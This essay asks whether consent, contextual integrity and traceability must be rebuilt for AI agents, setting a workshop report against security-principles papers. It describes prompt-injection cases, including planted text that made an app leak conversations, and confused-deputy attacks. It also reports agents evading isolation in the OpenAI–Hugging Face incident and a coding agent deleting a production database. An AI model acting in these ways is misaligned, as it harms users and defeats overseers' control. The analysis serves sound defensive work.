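# Do consent, contextual integrity and traceability need to be rethought for AI agents?

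## The concepts and the systems they were made for

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, browsers or payment services. Developers are building agents for research, coding, planning and transactions, according to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Much of this work involves personal information and access to someone's accounts. Security and privacy researchers have several concepts for judging such uses, including consent; contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004; and traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an outcome came about. These concepts are older than today's agents, and researchers disagree about whether they still work. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an expert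 workshop report, that agents call for "reconceptualisation rather than refinement".

### What an agent does

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, calls the existing definitions "nebulous" and does not add another. Instead, it looks for four properties: autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, the ability to change things in the outside world, and generality. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls (requests from the model to run other software) on its own, and it needed write access to a computer, so that it could alter things as well as read them.

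*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's mechanism as a loop of perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing the consequences, which repeats until the system reaches its goal or runs out of budget. In an example expanded from Jenkins and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book dinner. The model plans to choose a restaurant, send the details and read the answer. It calls a booking tool, which sends the user's name, phone number, address and dietary condition to a restaurant. The restaurant declines. Its reply is added to the model's input, the model selects a second restaurant, and the tool sends the same four items there. The second restaurant also declines, so the agent sends them to a third, which accepts, and the loop ends.

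A fixed program can also book a table, but a programmer has written down its control flow, the order in which the steps run, beforehand, including what happens after a refusal. In an agent, the language model decides the control flow while the program is running, as *CyberRAG* (2025), a paper on a tool for classifying cyber attacks, explains. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) makes the same contrast in its summary of the ICO's report on agents, where it says that traditional software typically solves a problem in a fixed way.

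A plain chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. According to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots therefore often cause harm through a user who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. But the line between chatbots and agents has been moving. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts the newer chat assistants as agents, but not chatbots that keep nothing from one conversation to the next. The newer assistants qualify because of how memory and tools shape their behaviour, not just because they have them. When a tool call could have serious effects, such an assistant considers those effects, then makes the call, changes it or checks with the user.

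*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides memory into the active conversation, stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. It also notes that a tool call can have irreversible effects, and that its results usually return to the model's working text with no indication of how far to trust them. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, adds that an agent is autonomous enough to act without human approval of each step.

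Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. Because one agent can delegate to another, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services, "human or AI". In its example, a person uses a chatbot that calls on a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. On this definition, the chatbot is the second agent's user.

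### Consent and authorisation

Consent is a person's informed, specific, free and revocable agreement to a use of their data or to an act that affects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as one party agreeing to another party's act "under a certain description". A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has agreed to an examination, so the same touch for some other purpose would fall outside the agreement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", as quoted in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How Informed Consent is described in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. The European Commission lists the possibility of withdrawal among the conditions for consent.

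Authorisation is a technical or legal grant of access. The US standards agency NIST defines it as "access privileges granted to a user, program, or process", which does not mention the person whose data is accessed. Authorisation can therefore exist without consent. If a hospital gives a clerk's account access to every patient file, the clerk can open a neighbour's record without the neighbour's consent. A patient may also consent to a specialist reading their file when the specialist's account has no access to it.

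### Contextual integrity

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy is preserved when personal information flows according to the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. She rejects accounts that equate privacy with secrecy or with a person's control over data. On her theory, sharing personal information is not wrong in itself. An informational norm is a social rule about what information may pass, from whom to whom, about whom and on what condition. Some of these norms are laws, but many are unwritten, such as the norm against telling others about a friend's marital troubles.

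Five parameters describe any flow, and a full description needs a value for each of them.

| Parameter | Meaning | When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the information is about | The patient |
| Sender | The party that passes the information on | The patient |
| Recipient | The party that receives it | The doctor |
| Attribute | The kind of information | Symptoms |
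| Transmission principle | The condition under which it flows | In confidence |

Suppose the doctor now sells the information about the patient's symptoms to the patient's employer. The data subject and the attribute stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change. Changing even one parameter creates a different flow whose justification needs to be reassessed, as *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) stresses in a study of AI companies that refer users' conversations to the authorities. Small changes can matter a good deal. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle because people in the street can see who is looking at them but not who is watching on camera. She is answering defenders of the cameras, who say that anyone passing by could see the same people anyway.

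Consent enters the theory through the transmission principle, the least intuitive of the five. Some norms allow a flow only if the data subject consents, but consent is one of many possible conditions, which also include confidentiality, reciprocity, purchase and legal duty. The consent need not be the subject's own, since a norm may require a parent's. A search warrant is also a transmission principle, one that combines a judge's authorisation with a showing of probable cause. The subject's consent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow to satisfy contextual integrity.

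*Privacy in Context*, an online glossary of the theory by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out the steps for evaluating a practice. The analyst identifies the social context, describes the flow by the five parameters, identifies the norms that govern such flows in that context, and compares the flow with the norms. If the flow fits the norms, it is in conformance and the analysis stops. If it departs from a norm, it is a breach, which counts as a prima facie violation. If no existing norm covers the flow, there is a lacuna. Lacunas can occur because norms do not govern every conceivable flow of information, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that where no norm applies, the appropriateness of a flow may be indeterminate.

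If there is a breach or a gap in the norms, the analyst moves to a second stage and weighs the harms and benefits for everyone affected, including shifts in power; moral and political principles such as fairness and autonomy; and the purposes of the context itself. The third consideration is the distinctive one. If patients fear that their doctors will disclose what they say, some will lie or stay away, and healthcare will be less effective. The same reasoning can count against the individual, since a doctor who reports an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes may still serve the purposes of medicine.

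Nissenbaum has changed her account of this second stage. In her earlier version, the analyst compared a new practice with the established one it disturbed, and favoured the established one by default. But audiences kept raising practices that had no obvious predecessor. By 2019 she had concluded that the analyst could skip the comparison and go straight from mapping the flow to considering interests, values and purposes.

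*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) criticises conformance on the grounds that a theory built on existing norms cannot show what is wrong with a harmful practice once everyone has got used to it. The glossary is open to this objection because its procedure ends as soon as a flow conforms. Nissenbaum's own definition is less open to it because it requires conformity to *legitimate* norms, which leaves room to question a norm that only serves the powerful. She concedes that critical theorists may find her trust in settled norms naive.

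### Traceability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how an outcome came about, including the actors, data, versions and approvals involved. Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that an investigator should be able to learn how people built a system and for what purpose, as well as what it did, because a record of its actions alone does not explain why it behaves as it does.

Security engineers have a narrower requirement, which they treat as part of accountability. NIST's glossary calls for an entity's actions to be "traced uniquely to that entity", which helps people isolate faults, detect intruders and take legal action. A related NIST design principle, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Accountability And Traceability*, concerns the entity on whose behalf an action is taken. These are usually the same party when an employee deletes a file, but they can be different parties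 when a program acts for somebody.

### Bounded, deterministic, attributable

Jenkins and colleagues say that researchers developed the field's basic concepts for "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems". They do not define the three adjectives, but the meanings are fairly clear from what the concepts are used for.

A system is bounded if someone can say in advance which components, parties and data belong to it. Consent depends on this, since a person can hardly agree to a use of data by parties whom nobody can describe. So does contextual integrity, because the analyst has to name a recipient and a context. Determinism means that the same input produces the same behaviour, so a tester can check a program once and expect the result to hold, and an investigator can rerun the program after an accident. For the person who consents, predictability matters more than determinism, because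 a deterministic program can still surprise everyone who uses it. Traceability also requires attributability, which means that each action can be linked to an identifiable person or organisation.

Older systems met these conditions only in part. Boundaries were already weakening in the 1980s, when US agencies began matching databases. An official could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees and find people who were claiming welfare while on the government payroll, which neither list showed on its own. Congress responded in 1988 with a law on computer matching. Networks and outsourcing weakened the boundaries further, as companies' customer records moved to hosting firms and their subcontractors.

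Conventional software was never fully deterministic either. A program that serves many users at once can behave differently depending on whose request arrives first, and an update can change how it behaves after it has been tested. Machine learning made behaviour harder to predict, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data and changes when developers retrain it.

NIST calls attributability a "security goal", and the term fits because administrators have to create it. They do so by issuing individual accounts, keeping logs and forbidding staff to share passwords, and it lapses when they stop.

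Contextual integrity had difficulties before AI agents arrived. In 2019, Nissenbaum wrote of technical developments "bursting boundaries of once-sound concepts", with sensors and machine learning in mind. She thinks the theory can deal with facts that a machine infers from other data, but she sees a deeper problem in raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, which have no evident meaning and so fall under no norm. *What's Privacy Good for?* therefore goes a little too far when it says that the theory leaves out inferred facts as well as fine-grained data such as browsing behaviour.

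Anyone who claims that agents have broken the old concepts has to show either that agents differ enough in degree from earlier systems to matter, or that they fail in some way that networks and machine learning did not. Pointing out that agents are unbounded, unpredictable or hard to attribute isn't enough, because earlier systems were already a little of each, and people went on using the concepts for them with some success.

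### Three meanings of the claim

Saying that a concept "needs reconceptualising" can mean that researchers should abandon it because no version of it will work, or that they should keep it but change its meaning or the conditions under which it applies. It can also mean only that people need better tools for applying the existing concept. Providing those tools is not strictly reconceptualisation, though writers on agents often present a missing tool as a faulty idea.

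The history of the word "death" shows the difference between revising a concept, finding a new tool to apply it, and abandoning it. According to *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), before the twentieth century death meant that the heart had stopped. Under that definition every heart transplant kills the patient, so the definition changed to brain death. People kept the concept and revised its meaning. A more sensitive heart monitor would have been a new tool for applying the old definition. Abandoning the concept would have meant that doctors stopped asking whether a patient was dead and asked about separate organs instead.

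Philosophers distinguish a concept's content, the description of what it is about, from its extension, the things that fit the description. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of "bachelor", whose content is "unmarried man" and whose extension is all unmarried men. A new technology can add to a concept's extension without changing its content, so a definition need not change just because agents are new.

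A rough test for sorting the cases is to imagine that everyone involved has perfect tools, with complete logs and unlimited time to read them. If the existing definition would then lead to the right verdict, the problem lies in the tools. If it would lead to a wrong verdict or none, the definition needs revision, and if no revision would help, there may be a case for abandoning it. Nissenbaum has come close to accepting a sixth parameter, for how a recipient uses information, and adding it would plainly revise contextual integrity. The test does not settle cases where a norm is missing, because the theory already provides for missing norms. A society that adopts a new norm for agents adds to its norms and leaves the theory unchanged.

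Any proposal to revise a concept also depends on what the concept is for. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes as working out the purposes a concept should serve and then redesigning it to serve them. The purpose of traceability is reasonably clear. Kroll treats it as a means to accountability. The purpose of consent is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven rival rationales for it, including protection from harm, autonomy, trust and the prevention of abuse, and finds difficulties with each one it examines closely. Someone who values consent as protection might accept a version for agents that someone who values it as autonomy would refuse.

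## The argument that the concepts must be rebuilt

The call to rethink these concepts came out of a workshop at the Universitat Politècnica de València from 11 to 13 March 2026. Thirty experts from universities, companies and governments in Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US discussed how AI agents might affect security and privacy. Jenkins and 24 co-authors published the results in July.

### The Valencia workshop

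The organisers used horizon scanning, a method for exploring trends and risks in fields that change quickly. The lead researcher opened with an overview of agents and a worked example, the personal assistant OpenClaw. The participants then split into three fixed groups, each with two facilitators. The groups spent the first day listing likely uses of agents and the problems these might cause, the second discussing what makes those problems hard to solve, and the third discussing what researchers, developers and policymakers should do.

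In each session, people wrote down ideas alone, compared them in groups of four or five, and then grouped similar notes into clusters, a method called affinity mapping. After every session, the facilitators combined the three groups' results and used the summary to set up the next day's work. The authors later used a language model to help summarise the moderators' notes and cluster the themes.

Four themes came out of this: who is responsible for what an agent does, what users can authorise, whom an agent serves, and what happens when it fails. Consent and contextual integrity come under what users can authorise, and traceability comes mostly under responsibility.

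A workshop like this is a good way to find out what informed people are worried about, but it can't show that a concept fails. Thirty specialists will think of problems that a single author would miss, and having them write alone first gives the quieter ones a chance. To show that contextual integrity fails, someone has to apply it to a particular flow of information and get a wrong verdict or none. The workshop had no such step, and none of its three daily topics was whether the field's concepts are adequate. The demand to rethink the concepts appears in the paper's conclusion, where the authors describe a pattern they see across the four themes but report no vote on it.

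The three groups were also not independent of one another. They all heard the same briefing, saw the same example and, from the second day on, worked from a shared summary, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### The argument and how to strengthen it

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers developed the basic concepts of security and privacy for bounded, deterministic, attributable systems.
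2. AI agents are not bounded, deterministic or attributable.
3. Therefore the concepts need reconceptualisation, and refining them will not be enough.

Jenkins and colleagues list five concepts: consent, contextual integrity, traceability, certification and vulnerability. Most of their evidence is about the agents. One workflow may combine a model, a retrieval system and outside tools that different companies maintain, so it is hard to say where the system ends. An agent may behave differently alongside other agents than it did when tested alone, and Jenkins and colleagues regard this as a structural feature that better testing will not remove. Security logs also do not clearly separate people's actions from their agents' actions.

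Defenders of the existing concepts can point out that older systems fell short in the same three ways. One reply is that agents fall short in all three at once, whereas engineers used to make up for one missing property by relying on the others. A hosting firm that took over a company's customer records still had a contract, and its software did much the same thing every day. Programmers had still written every action that a busy server could take, even if the order varied. An agent that chooses its own services as it goes may have no contract with them, no fixed sequence of actions, and no clear record of who decided what, so engineers could not rely on one property to make up for another. Jenkins and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their examples and explains why a difference of degree might matter.

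The philosophical paper *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* suggests another way to strengthen the case: technology can disrupt the inferences people draw from one concept to another, whether or not any single concept changes. Suppose a company's log shows that an employee's account sent out a confidential file. Investigators used to infer that the employee had sent it, or that someone had stolen the password. If the employee has lent the account to an agent, both conclusions may be false, because the agent may have sent the file after reading an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. "Authorisation" and "traceability" still mean what they did, but investigators can no longer rely on the old inference from one to the other.

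This is probably the most defensible version of the argument, since it doesn't depend on finding a faulty definition. But its conclusion is weaker. If the definitions are sound and only an inference has failed, people may be able to repair the inference, for instance by giving agents their own accounts.

### Whether the conclusion follows

A concept developed for one kind of system may not depend on that kind of system. The history of consent, contextual integrity and traceability therefore supports rebuilding them only if applying them leads to wrong verdicts, or none, once the conditions they were developed for are gone.

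It looks doubtful that the concepts depend on determinism. A patient who consents to an operation lets a surgeon make decisions that neither of them can foresee, and surgeons are not deterministic. Nissenbaum's standard examples of contextual integrity involve doctors, teachers and friends, who are not deterministic either. An investigator can work out what caused a surgeon's mistake from notes and witnesses, without repeating the operation. Certification depends more directly on repeatable behaviour, but licensing boards certify pilots and doctors too. Consent does depend on a system's boundaries, and traceability on attributability, so anyone testing the argument's premise has to check each concept against each property.

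Some security researchers accept the premise for their own field. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that existing security architectures rely on "deterministic entities, static permissions, and predictable interactions", and treat departures from expected behaviour as potential violations. Access control is difficult, for example, because an agent that is allowed to open a sensitive file may still retrieve more than it needs or pass the contents to the wrong tool. The paper's remedy is a set of new architectural capabilities, and proposing these does not imply that the concept of authorisation is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that security researchers have long studied how to build secure systems from unreliable components, so it is unlikely that the whole field assumed components were reliable.

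Computer ethicists had a similar dispute thirty years ago. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner (1996) argued that computers raise ethical issues for which no other machine offers a satisfactory analogy. One of his reasons was that programmers routinely write programs "whose behavior defies inspection". He estimated that testing every possible input to a simple routine for entering a name, an address and a phone number would take about 10<sup>66</sup> test cases. Since the unpredictability of ordinary software was already an argument for new ethical thinking then, it is harder to believe that the concepts in use since all presuppose predictable software.

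Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, preferred to call computer-ethical issues "new species of traditional moral issues". They still involve privacy, harm and responsibility, but with a new feature that makes the old norms difficult to apply. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, argued that a unique topic does not require a unique discipline, and that a new moral problem may need only some adaptation of an old theory. Similarly, the need for new concepts does not follow from the fact that agents are a new kind of system.

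This does not mean that old ideas carry over automatically. Johnson's best example is software ownership. Patent, copyright and trade secrecy law all existed before computers, but lawmakers couldn't apply them until they had decided whether a program was the expression of an idea, a process for changing a machine, or a series of mental steps. No existing fact made one answer correct, and their choice partly settled what software was. Floridi and Sanders went further and proposed a new ethical theory because they thought computing was novel enough to make the standard theories inadequate as a foundation, although they rejected the quick inference from novelty to a new theory. Similarly, a particular concept may still need to be rebuilt for agents, but someone has to show this with cases in which that concept fails.

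### Abandoning, revising or better tools

The premises also don't settle what should happen to the concepts. Jenkins and colleagues rule out mere refinement in their conclusion, which leaves revising or abandoning them. The body of their paper is more varied on this question.

They are cautious on accountability. The law already imposes duties on the companies that build and use AI, and they say the challenge is to make these fragmented duties work across a whole chain of suppliers. Many of their research proposals are for tools, such as layered audit trails, privacy-preserving logs and hard-coded gates before risky actions. A better audit trail would help an investigator find out how an outcome came about, but it would not change what the investigator is trying to find out.

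Other proposals would change what a word covers. One would extend "breach" to include discriminatory outcomes, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as security violations and failed tasks. Another would extend "vulnerability" to anyone who gradually comes to depend on an agent and confide in it, since membership of a marginalised group doesn't capture that risk. These are real revisions, though sycophancy and security violations may be too different to share a term.

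The authors discuss intersectionality, the idea that identities such as race, class and disability combine to produce particular forms of disadvantage. They say that it needs both reconceptualisation and operationalisation, which are "usefully treated as separate". Their conclusion does not separate the two for consent and traceability, which makes it much harder to tell what they are asking for.

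Participants disagreed about contextual integrity. Some argued that researchers must discard the theory because agents act in a space that does not yet have well-defined norms. Others thought that its central intuition was sound and that only its operationalisation had to adapt. The authors say that the challenge is "not necessarily" a reason to abandon the theory, though they also want new frameworks that do more than extend the existing ones. Their conclusion gives a single verdict on five concepts, including one on which their participants disagreed. It also leaves open whether the existing vocabulary is sufficient or whether new categories of risk need names. Both statements can be true, since people can keep a word and change its meaning, but the second is much more tentative.

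### Other calls for rethinking

Lawyers and privacy researchers have reached similar positions, usually with a more conventional remedy. A post in the National Law Review calls for rethinking privacy law, arguing that agents challenge its assumptions about consent, purpose limitation and what counts as personal data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that extending existing controls through new legislation "will not suffice". It proposes instead that agents process personal data only as far as the user's task requires, and depart from that baseline only with demonstrably informed consent. This would be a large change to the legal default, but data minimisation and informed consent are familiar ideas. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) argues that agents "fundamentally destabilize existing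 privacy paradigms", but its solution is also a framework grounded in established privacy theory.

*From rights to runtime* (Navaie, 2025) starts from the same change, from systems that answer questions to systems that act, but draws the opposite conclusion. Navaie writes that "we do not need a new privacy theory for agents", only enforceable and observable controls that build existing rights into how a product behaves. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore about what to call the work. A researcher who builds a system to check consent during a task could describe the work as rethinking consent or as enforcing it.

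In the legal survey *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined how eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks define agentic AI. They argue that the EU's AI Act relies on a fixed "intended purpose", although a developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. The Act also separates the provider who develops a system from the deployer who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this separation no longer holds when a company builds an agent around someone else's open model and connects it to a live database.

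Osmond and Jego's argument so far resembles the Valencia argument, but they also criticise the ICO for worrying that an agent's purposes might be too wide. They reply that an agent is bound by its instructions and by the tools it can use, and that if it reads too much personal data, a developer has failed to restrict its access. They overstate how far instructions bind an agent, since a model may fail to follow them. Their point about tools is stronger. If an agent's only tool reads a calendar, it can't send an email, however unpredictable its reasoning. An agent can therefore be both non-deterministic and bounded, provided that the restrictions hold, though *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that agents may exploit the systems meant to confine them. The argument that agents lose all three properties at once thus applies best to agents with broad access, and much less to ones with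 a few well-chosen tools.

Security researchers have made more ambitious proposals. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue that agents have to act on observations they cannot trust, and so need new systems to protect the integrity of their input, processing and output. In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of integrity to behaviour. The four layers of their 4C framework are based on how human societies protect themselves. They illustrate it with a team that responds to cyber attacks, in which separate agents sort alerts, collect logs, make repairs and check approvals.

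| Layer | What it covers | A failure in the incident team |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Software, memory, tools and permissions | An attacker plants a false memory that an infected machine is already isolated |
| Connection | Communication and delegation between agents | An impostor poses as the agent that checks approvals |
| Cognition | Beliefs, goals and plans | An agent aims to close tickets instead of resolving incidents |
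| Compliance | Legal, ethical and organisational limits | Nobody can reconstruct who authorised a repair |

Traditional security protects assets such as data and computers. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that an agent can use only authorised tools and still cause harm, because its beliefs have drifted from reality or its goals have gone wrong. They therefore want researchers to move from protecting assets to protecting "behavioral integrity". They also want a move from defence in depth, which puts several barriers in an attacker's way, to a "defense of intentions".

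This adds to what security protects and leaves most existing protections unchanged. The Core layer relies on isolation and least privilege (giving a component only the access its task needs), and the Compliance layer requires actions to be attributable and auditable, which is traceability in its ordinary sense. Abuadbba and colleagues present the framework as a complement to existing security. They also describe it as conceptual, with metrics and tests still to come. Harm through authorised access isn't new either, since employers have always faced staff who misuse the access their jobs require.

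The idea that an agent's security should defend intentions leaves open whose intentions it should defend. The framework refers in different places to the intent of the user, the institution and the designer, and these can conflict. For example, a customer may ask a shop's agent for a refund that the shop would rather not pay.

One of the framework's own examples shows that the classification of a failure depends on how it is described. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Abuadbba and colleagues class this as a failure of cognition, in which an agent planned far ahead without effective limits. A security engineer could call it a failure of access control, because an agent without permission to delete the database could not have deleted it, whatever it had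 planned.

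## The argument that established security principles still apply

Restricting an agent's tools can limit what it does even if its model is unpredictable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities (May 2026, later revised), argues more generally that developers should treat an agent's model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. They control which files a program can open, so they don't need to know whether it is malicious.

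The more common approach is to train the model to resist attacks, above all prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent acts on it as if it came from the user. The paper acknowledges that such training helps. But attackers have repeatedly defeated trained defences, first in image recognition and then in language models, so the paper argues for protection that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. This would also cover an agent that misreads its instructions, or whose training has given it a goal nobody intended.

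### Five principles

In this design, the agent can only request actions, such as sending a file. A trusted component called a reference monitor checks every request against a policy before allowing or refusing it. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can loosen it. The trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, includes the monitor, the policy and the operating system, but not the model. If the model issues a request to email out a password file and the monitor refuses it, no security violation has occurred.

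*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on five security principles, some of which go back to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. It maps eleven attacks on agents to these principles. The last two columns show how many attacks breach each principle, according to the paper's table and its text respectively.

| Principle | What it requires | Table | Text |
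|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the access its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request, and nothing can bypass it | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects users, administrators and developers to make mistakes | 2 | 1 |

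The characteristic weakness of agents also predates them. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

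The compiler had its own permissions while acting on a user's request, and it had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have had one for the billing records. An agent that reads a stranger's web page while logged in to its owner's email is in much the same position. The main difference is that an attacker can now redirect the agent with ordinary sentences. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, uses Hardy's term "confused deputy" for attacks in which one agent gains access through another.

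### Eleven attacks

In one of the eleven attacks, an attacker planted instructions in a document or web page. ChatGPT's Mac app read the instructions and saved them to its long-term memory, and from then on it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three security principles that were violated. The first is tamper resistance, because the app presumably treated its memory as trusted, yet a stranger's text could alter it. The second is least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it. The third is secure information flow, because private conversations reached an outsider.

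The paper's table, however, does not mark the memory case as a breach of least privilege, and it also differs from the text on two other attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis, also left least privilege out of the memory case. An attack can evidently fit more or fewer principles depending on which missing safeguard the analyst has in mind. Secure information flow fits all eleven attacks, including one in which a coding agent rewrote its own settings and ran an attacker's commands. The principle is so broad that it doesn't give a developer much idea of what to build.

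Matching an attack to a security principle afterwards does not show that the principle could have prevented it. To prevent it, someone would have had to write a policy that forbade the harmful action and still allowed the user's task, without knowing what the attack would be. The paper often says that nobody can reliably do this yet. For one attack on the coding agent Devin, it suggests limiting a tool to a safe range of uses, but adds that the safe range may depend on what the user has asked for. In another case, the developers of Anthropic's Claude Code knew the principle and were trying to apply it. Claude Code already required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but they had mistakenly exempted one.

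The analysis is better evidence about whether established concepts can describe failures than about whether they can prevent them. In every case, the researchers could describe what had gone wrong using only terms that are decades old. But they chose the cases themselves. Ten of the eleven come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the 2025 version, and all eleven involve an outside attacker. The cases therefore can't show whether the old terms are adequate for an agent that does harm without being attacked, which was one of the worries of the participants in Valencia.

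### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case with no outside attacker. Models that the company was testing in July 2026 got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to a failure to apply known principles, whereas some people take it as proof that no outside control will hold a capable model. The controls did not cover every indirect route, so mediation was incomplete. Agents that were supposed to be separate could exchange information, and they could use their access for more than its intended purpose, which breaches least privilege. On this reading, the remedy is to apply the principles across the whole system, including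 shared services. The paper adds that people can analyse an explicit policy and tighten it without losing existing protection, but can do neither with a model's training.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and drew a different lesson. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that she called focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations stay the same, will search for any remaining holes. She wants developers to produce models that are no longer motivated to cheat. OpenAI says it is doing some of both, with more isolated test environments and stricter alignment requirements.

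Cotra's objection brings out a weakness in the paper's reading. An analyst can describe almost any escape as incomplete mediation, since a complete monitor would by definition have stopped it, so it is hard to imagine an incident that would count against the principle. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can build a system that satisfies the principles and still lets agents work. By the paper's own account, this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose software. But even if Cotra is entirely right, her objection shows only that least privilege and complete mediation may not be enough, not that either is a faulty idea.

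### Where agents do not fit

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that agents "do not map naturally" to established security architectures. Most of the problems it concedes are with mechanisms, since the existing definitions would give the right answer if the tools were perfect, but at least one seems to be with a concept.

An agent's security policy has to change with its task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. An agent's developer can't do this because the tasks vary. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, and by now it may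 have read untrusted text that could influence a revised policy. Security engineers have always defined least privilege relative to a task, so the principle applies correctly to both requests, but they lack a safe way to produce a new policy each time.

Another language model could write the policy or judge each action as it comes, but then part of the trusted computing base would be probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and attackers can automate the search. Cryptography also allows a small probability of failure, but cryptographers can put an upper limit on it by relying on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. A trusted computing base can therefore include a probabilistic component if its probability of failure has a known limit, but nobody has such a limit for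 a language model.

A third difficulty is that users express their intentions in broader terms than the actions a system can control. A browser agent may work by clicking and typing, and no rule about clicks can express "do not share sensitive data". Engineers have found partial solutions. One system checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, because these show what a click did. Another has the model write its plan as program code, which existing tools can analyse before it runs. Better tools would narrow the gap, but they can't settle what "sensitive" means, since that depends on the context. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* uses contextual integrity to answer this. Medical details may go to a health app but not to a restaurant-booking service, and the paper proposes turning such norms into checks that run every time data moves. Security has always relied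 on judgements made outside the security system, such as a company's decision about which files are confidential.

Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where the labelled data may go. This is difficult with a language model because it mixes everything in its input, whereas an ordinary program can keep two pieces of data apart. The only safe assumption is that the model's output carries every label from its input. After a few steps, everything has every label and the agent can do almost nothing. Kim and colleagues report that current methods also slow agents down considerably.

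Perfect tracking would not fully remove this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a model acts on some data, its later output must reflect that data's influence, so a summary of ten emails depends on all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information has passed through instead of whether any has. This would modestly revise what a label means, though researchers were already measuring information flow this way before agents existed. The paper also points to declassification, an established practice of approving specific exceptions, but someone still has to decide which exceptions are safe.

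The separation of instructions from data is the strongest candidate for a conceptual problem. A conventional computer can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but an agent often has to follow instructions found in data, such as the documentation for an unfamiliar tool. The same sentence on a web page may be useful guidance for one task and an attack on another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists a precise definition of the separation among its open questions, so even a perfect enforcement tool would currently have no definition to apply.

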